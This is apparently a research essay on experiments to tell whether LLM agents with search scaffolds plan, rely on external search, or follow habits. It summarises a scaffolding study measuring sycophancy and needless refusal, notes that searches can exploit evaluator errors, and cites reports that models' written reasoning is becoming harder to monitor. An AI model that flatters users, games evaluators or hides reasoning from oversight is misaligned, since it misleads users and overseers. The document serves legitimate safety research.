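Developers usually run an agent inside a scaffold, which is code that manages its prompts, tools and intermediate steps. Search is one kind of scaffold. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether three other kinds change how safely models behave. It scored 60,112 answers from six models on tests of social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

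| Scaffold | What it does | Average change in measured safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Alternates between reasoning and actions | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | Uses several model calls in different roles | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question between separate calls and combines the results | −7.3 points |

Much of the fall with map-reduce may have come from a change in the question. When the program split a multiple-choice question, it usually left out the answer options, so the model answered an open-ended question in the separate calls. Changing the format alone, without a scaffold, moved scores on several of the tests by about 5 to 20 points. Gringras attributes that gap to how safety was measured, not to a change in the model's underlying safety.

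The averages also combine opposite effects in different models. With the same map-reduce code and the same questions, the share of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and rose by 18.8 points for Llama 4. A result for one scaffolded model may therefore not hold for another.

None of these scaffolds used a learned evaluator to choose among continuations, and none of the tests measured persistence towards a goal. Studies of search have mostly measured accuracy. In 2024, Bellos and co-authors found that tree-of-thought prompting, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning, was relatively ineffective for reasoning about the steps of everyday goal-oriented tasks. Wei and colleagues report large gains from tree search in mathematics and programming, where software can check the result, but usually only marginal gains in open-ended writing. Many of the goals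 people give agents are closer to open-ended writing, where search depends on an evaluator whose scores are hard to check.

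## Tests that would tell a planner from a guided predictor

Suppose a language model with an evaluator and a search procedure orders supplies for a factory, and copper wire always arrives on time. At least three hypotheses could explain this success:

- *Search hypothesis.* The pursuit of the goal lies in the external search. The model proposes plausible steps, and the search looks ahead, compares scores and assembles the steps into a plan.
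- *Planner hypothesis.* The model has learned to plan. Its own computation compares ways of getting the wire, and it proposes steps from the best one.
- *Habit hypothesis.* The model has learned routines, such as emailing the usual supplier when stocks are low. The evaluator only filters out attempts that go wrong.

All three predict that the wire arrives, so researchers can't tell them apart by watching the system at its usual work. They have to change something and see what happens. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes interventions to distinguish systems that store information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. A real system may also combine the three, for example by planning short tasks and following routines in long ones.

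### Swapping the evaluator and removing the search

The easiest test is to replace the evaluator with one that favours orders for steel rods, while keeping the model, the prompt and the search code the same. Under the search hypothesis, the system should order rods about as skilfully as it ordered wire, just as swapping the scores of A and B earlier changed which one the search chose. If the model plans, its proposals should still serve the old goal of ordering wire, which the prompt still states. Under the habit hypothesis, the system should succeed only if the model already has a routine for ordering rods.

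Best-of-n sampling shows how much filtering alone can achieve. If the model completes a rod order in 5% of its attempts, a program that picks from sixteen finished attempts can succeed at most 1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 56% of the time. If a step-by-step search does much better with the same number of tokens, it is probably assembling sequences that the model rarely writes by itself.

The swap can also fail because the new evaluator is less accurate, or because the model has learned little about rods. Researchers should therefore choose two equally accurate evaluators, and two goals that the model achieves equally often when prompted to.

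Removing the search shows what the model can do alone. The search hypothesis predicts that success will mostly disappear. The planner hypothesis predicts that success will persist, even on unfamiliar orders, while the habit hypothesis predicts that it will persist only on familiar ones.

This test removes computation along with search, so the model should get as many tokens for its own reasoning as the search used. A model trained inside a search may still fail because it has come to depend on the search. Success is also ambiguous, because the weights may store what earlier searches found, as MuZero's network did to a large extent.

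A suitable comparison is a copy of the model that never trained with search. In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) recommend identical copies because any consistent difference between them must come from their different histories. Each copy needs to be run repeatedly, since even identical models sample different outputs.

### Making the outcome worthless

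Psychologists have a similar problem with animals. An animal that presses a lever for food may want the food or may press out of habit. *Investigating habits* describes an early experiment by Adams that distinguished the two. After the animals had learned to press the lever, Adams made the food worthless to them by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, then gave them the lever again. An animal that kept pressing as before would be acting from habit. Animals with only moderate training pressed less, so they had been acting to get the food.

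The lever gives no food during this test. If it did, the animal could learn from the result that pressing is no longer worthwhile, and even a habit would fade.

Schulz and Scheuber describe a version of this devaluation test for language-model agents. Experimenters train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, by rewarding certain responses to cues. They then set the reward to zero in a separate phase, or tell the copies that the outcome is now worthless, and test both without feedback.

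In a system with search, the result depends on whether the model or the evaluator gets the new information. Suppose the factory stops using copper wire. If the model plans, telling it this should be enough to change its proposals. Under the search hypothesis, the system should keep ordering wire until someone updates the evaluator, then stop at once. Under the habit hypothesis, the model should keep proposing wire orders whichever part is updated, and an updated evaluator would reject each one.

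A text predictor might pass this test without planning, because the sentence "we no longer need wire" makes a wire order an unlikely continuation. Setting the reward to zero without comment avoids this problem. Schulz and Scheuber also suggest a "told copy", an untrained copy that reads a description of the training. If the told copy behaves like the trained agent, the description alone may explain the result.

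Besides habit, an agent can fail because it doesn't know which action leads to which outcome, so Schulz and Scheuber add a test of that knowledge. They also propose switching off the pathway from cue to response. An agent with an overly strong habit should then respond to the outcome's value again, but one with poor knowledge of its actions' outcomes should not. This works only if researchers can find separate pathways for habits and goals inside the network.

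Sometimes the outcome hasn't lost its value. In earlier studies, many people kept pressing a key for a snack after eating their fill of it, which looked like habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that some of them still wanted the snack for later. They trained students for one or three days with money as the reward, then turned one outcome into a loss. Most of the 107 students they analysed adjusted their responses, and the length of training made no difference. Students who misunderstood the instructions were more likely to look habitual. An equivalent check for a language model would offer it a direct choice between the devalued outcome and another one.

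Devaluation also reveals little if the outcome never motivated the agent. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) had seven models write essays, translations and other texts for outcomes they valued to different degrees. Judges who didn't know the outcomes compared the texts. The study reports a gap between the models' preferences and their behavior, so a model may rank an outcome highly without working harder for it.

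Passing the test isn't proof of planning either. As *Predictive representations* (2024) explains, a learner can store predictions of what each action leads to and combine them with current values. This is called a successor representation. For a single order, the calculation is

value of an action = Σ (stored chance of each outcome) × (current worth of that outcome)

Suppose the supplier North delivers wire 90% of the time and rods 10%, while South delivers wire 20% of the time and rods 80%. If only wire has value, North scores 0.9 and South scores 0.2. If only rods have value, North scores 0.1 and South scores 0.8, so the agent switches to South without looking ahead.

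Experimenters can detect stored predictions by changing what the actions lead to. If the agent learns that North and South have exchanged warehouses, a planner should work out that it must now order from the other supplier. An agent with a stored table will use the old probabilities until it has new experience. The experiment should therefore include both this change and a change in what the outcomes are worth, because a planner adjusts to both, a successor representation adjusts only to the change in worth, and a simple habit adjusts to neither.

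A language model may also pick up a habit within a single conversation. Arike and colleagues tested for this by replacing an agent's earlier replies and tool calls with random strings while keeping the user's messages. An agent that only continued the pattern would write more nonsense and fail to use its tools. Repeating the devaluation test in a new conversation would show whether a habit comes from the model's weights or from the earlier conversation.

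### Blocking the usual route

If the usual supplier closes, a planner should find another without help. Under the search hypothesis, the system should recover only while the search is running. Under the habit hypothesis, it should keep writing to the closed supplier or switch to another familiar routine. The psychologist Edward Tolman studied such detours in rats. *The detour problem in a stochastic environment* (2017) notes that a learner with a model of its surroundings can adapt quickly when they change.

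*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) ran a similar test on transformers that write directions from one place to another. It forced the models off their chosen routes at random, always leaving a way to reach the destination. A model trained on shortest paths succeeded 99% of the time without detours but only 69% of the time when each move had a 1% chance of being a detour. A model trained on random walks succeeded 99% of the time at that 1% rate, and 74% of the time when the rate was 75%.

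The random-walk model did better on the test, even though its training routes didn't head efficiently for a destination. Those routes covered many unusual places, so the model probably learned a better map. A model can therefore succeed after a detour because its training data was broad, or fail because its map is bad rather than because it doesn't plan.

The follow-up *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) used harsher detours. At each step, with a probability of 0.75, the experimenters forced the legal move that the model rated least likely, as long as the goal stayed within reach. Over 10,000 trips, the model stopped at the goal 63.6% of the time, made an illegal move 25.6% of the time and stopped elsewhere in the rest. The model's internal signal for its position did not drop distinctly after single forced moves, but it was weaker on unlikely routes, which suggests that the model's tracking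 of its position gradually degraded. Before concluding that an agent can't plan around an obstacle, researchers should check that it still tracks its position correctly.

### Varying the compute budget

A system can use extra computation for external search or for the model's own reasoning, so experimenters should vary the two separately. The search hypothesis predicts that more search helps most. The planner hypothesis predicts that the model improves when it has more time to reason, as the Sokoban network did. If the system only filters routines, the gains should level off once it has sampled each useful routine a few times.

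Psychologists use time pressure in the same way, because they expect habits to act faster than deliberate choices. In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, participants had to respond to a picture on the third of three tones, 1.4 seconds after each trial began. The picture appeared 0.2 to 1.4 seconds into the trial, so they had at most 1.2 seconds to hold back a practised response. The study found that this devaluation test and another test of habits gave different results, which is a reason not to rely on one measure.

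For language models, extra search can lower quality if the evaluator has exploitable errors, so a drop in quality as search increases isn't evidence against the search hypothesis. Extra reasoning may also help a model recall a routine rather than compare plans.

### Reading and editing plans inside the model

The absence of a plan in a model's written reasoning is weak evidence that the model has none. Wang and co-authors (November 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), describe written reasoning as an increasingly weak basis for oversight, partly because models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

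Researchers can instead decode a plan from the activations before the model acts, edit it and see whether the behaviour changes to match. Under the planner hypothesis, changing the planned supplier from North to South should also change the steps in between, such as which price list the model opens. Under the habit hypothesis, an edit should change at most the next step or trigger a different routine. Under the search hypothesis, any full plan is in the search tree, so the search should discard proposals that the edit has made worse.

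The edits that redirected the Sokoban network's boxes are the best example of such a test so far. They show that the network uses its plan, but they don't on their own show that it compared this plan with others. A powerful probe may also compute a route from the map instead of reading one the model has made. An edit may change behaviour by damaging the network, so researchers need to compare it with random edits of the same size.

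Researchers can also alter a model's internal value signal. If the model uses the signal to choose between plans, raising it for one plan should make the model choose that plan more often. If the signal only affects whether the model continues or backtracks, as the value axis in Qwen3-8B mostly seems to, it could equally be part of a habit. Under the search hypothesis, altering the signal should have little effect unless the external evaluator uses it.

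*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model can also learn from such a signal. A model explores a maze it has never seen, and after each move the experimenters steer its activations along a "functional welfare axis". They then stop steering and test the model in the same conversation, without training its weights. If the signal works as a reward, the model should do better than one that was never steered, and reversing the signal should reverse what the model pursues. However, steering might act like a hint that the move was good, which a text predictor could follow without wanting anything.

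### Replacing the model's target

Wentworth goes further in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and proposes to "retarget the search". Researchers would find a model's internal search and its target, then replace that target with a new one, such as the user's intention, written in the model's own internal concepts. Wentworth intends this as a way to align an AI, but it could also test the planner hypothesis. If replacing "wire" with "rods" at one place in the network redirected everything the agent did, including on unfamiliar tasks, that would be strong evidence of a planner with a separate target.

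A search for wire may call itself to solve smaller problems, such as finding a phone number. Replacing the target of one of these smaller searches would change only one step, so Wentworth would replace only the target of the outermost search.

Some commenters on the essay doubt that capable systems will have a target that researchers can replace so neatly. One gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish. Researchers could make its search maximize its number of pawns, but the rules that make it fast are designed for winning, and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Another argued that if a model compares only ten plans, most of the planning goes into coming up with those ten. Given a new target, the model would then be choosing among plans made for the old one.

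Wentworth replied that some shortcuts work for many goals. In a maze, the straight-line distance is a useful guide to any destination, and people take on very different jobs with the same brain. These examples make retargeting plausible for some systems, but they don't show that training will produce such systems. The Sokoban network plans without a separate target to replace, so failing to retarget a model is weak evidence that it doesn't plan.

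The table summarizes the predictions and the main ways in which each test can mislead.

| Test | Search hypothesis | Planner hypothesis | Habit hypothesis | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the evaluator | System pursues the new goal | Proposals still serve the old goal | Works only if a routine fits | Less accurate new evaluator |
| Remove the search | Success mostly disappears | Success persists, even on new tasks | Success persists on familiar tasks | Less computation, or stored search results |
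| Make the outcome worthless | System stops when the evaluator changes | Model stops when told | Model keeps proposing it | Outcome keeps its value, or the model stores predictions |
| Block the usual route | Recovers only with search | Recovers alone | Repeats a routine | Poor map, or broad training data |
| Vary the compute | More search helps | More thinking helps | Gains soon level off | Errors in the evaluator |
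| Edit a decoded plan | Search discards worse proposals | Later steps follow the edit | At most the next step or routine changes | Damage to the network |
| Alter a value signal | Little effect | Choice of plan changes | Only persistence changes | Signal acts as a hint |
| Replace the target | Target is outside the model | All behaviour changes | No target to find | Target is mixed with the plan |

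### The grid-world study as a worked case

Arghal and colleagues combined several of these tests in their study of GPT-OSS-20B. The model had no external search or evaluator, so only the planner and habit hypotheses apply. They generated ten random grids for each combination of five grid sizes and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each grid. A run ended if the model took more than 1.5 times the minimum number of steps.

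Some of the model's behaviour looks like planning. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. Other behaviour looks more like habit. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Its success rate was 71.4%, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games.

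The model did badly when fog hid parts of the grid. It ran into walls, backtracked needlessly and walked towards dead ends it had already seen, and its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step. GPT-5.1-Thinking made the same mistakes, except that it didn't run into walls. This is evidence against robust planning on unfamiliar tasks, though remembering the grid may also have been difficult.

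The probe for upcoming moves had to predict up to ten at once, so that it couldn't derive later moves from its own earlier predictions. Its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% before the model reasoned to 66.5% afterward. Before the model reasoned, the probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, which is easy to beat because routes often continue in the same direction. The accuracy of the decoded map of the grid fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. The model may have been replacing its map with a decision about the next move.

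The editing test used pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, so that no move was right in both. Arghal and colleagues replaced the model's activations on one grid with those from the other. Replacing them in a single layer had no effect in any of 456 trials. Replacing them in every layer changed the model's move when the edit was made at the text of the grid or at the token just before the answer. The model's move did not change in 144 control trials, where the right move was the same in both grids.

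The successful edits don't show that the model plans. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is nearly the same as showing the model the other grid, and replacing them just before the answer copies a decision the model has already computed. The study therefore can't distinguish a planner from a model with good heuristics for reading grids. Blocking the path partway through a run, or editing a decoded route several moves ahead, would test for planning more directly.

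### An experiment that separates value from search

Hamrick and colleagues varied where MuZero used search but always kept its value function. A fuller experiment with language models would vary both search and the value function, in training and in use. Its tasks would need software that checks finished attempts, such as a simulation of the factory.

| Parts present | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
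| Neither | Model learns from separate attempts, compared with their group average | Model makes one attempt |
| Value function only | A critic gives credit to each step | Model sees its score after each step, but no program selects |
| Search only | Model learns from a tree scored by finished attempts | Program searches a tree scored by finished attempts |
| Both | Model learns from a tree guided by the value function | Program searches a tree guided by the value function |

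Four ways of training the model and four ways of running it give sixteen combinations. All the copies should start from the same weights and train on the same tasks with the same amount of generated text. Each combination should get the same number of tokens when it runs, so a model without search should use the tokens search would have taken for extra reasoning. Each kind of training needs several runs, because copies trained the same way can differ by chance. Adding a condition in which the evaluator's scores are randomly shuffled would show how much of any gain comes from the evaluator's judgment and how much from the extra computation.

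The researchers would then test every combination on familiar tasks, on tasks whose usual outcome has become worthless and on tasks with a blocked route. They could measure whether value and search do more together than separately:

interaction = (both − search only) − (value only − neither)

Suppose the system finds a way around a blocked route 20% of the time with neither part in use, 25% with the value function alone, 35% with search alone and 70% with both. The value function then adds 5 percentage points without search and 35 with it. The interaction is the difference, 30 points, so most of the 50-point gain depends on having both parts.

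If the search hypothesis is right, these results should depend mainly on how the system runs and very little on how the model was trained. If the habit hypothesis is right, training with either part may improve performance on familiar tasks, but every copy should do badly on blocked routes when it runs alone. If training with value or search teaches the model to plan, copies trained that way should still find new routes with both parts removed. Comparing copies trained with and without a critic would also help show whether a network can learn to plan without a value function, which the Sokoban studies left open.
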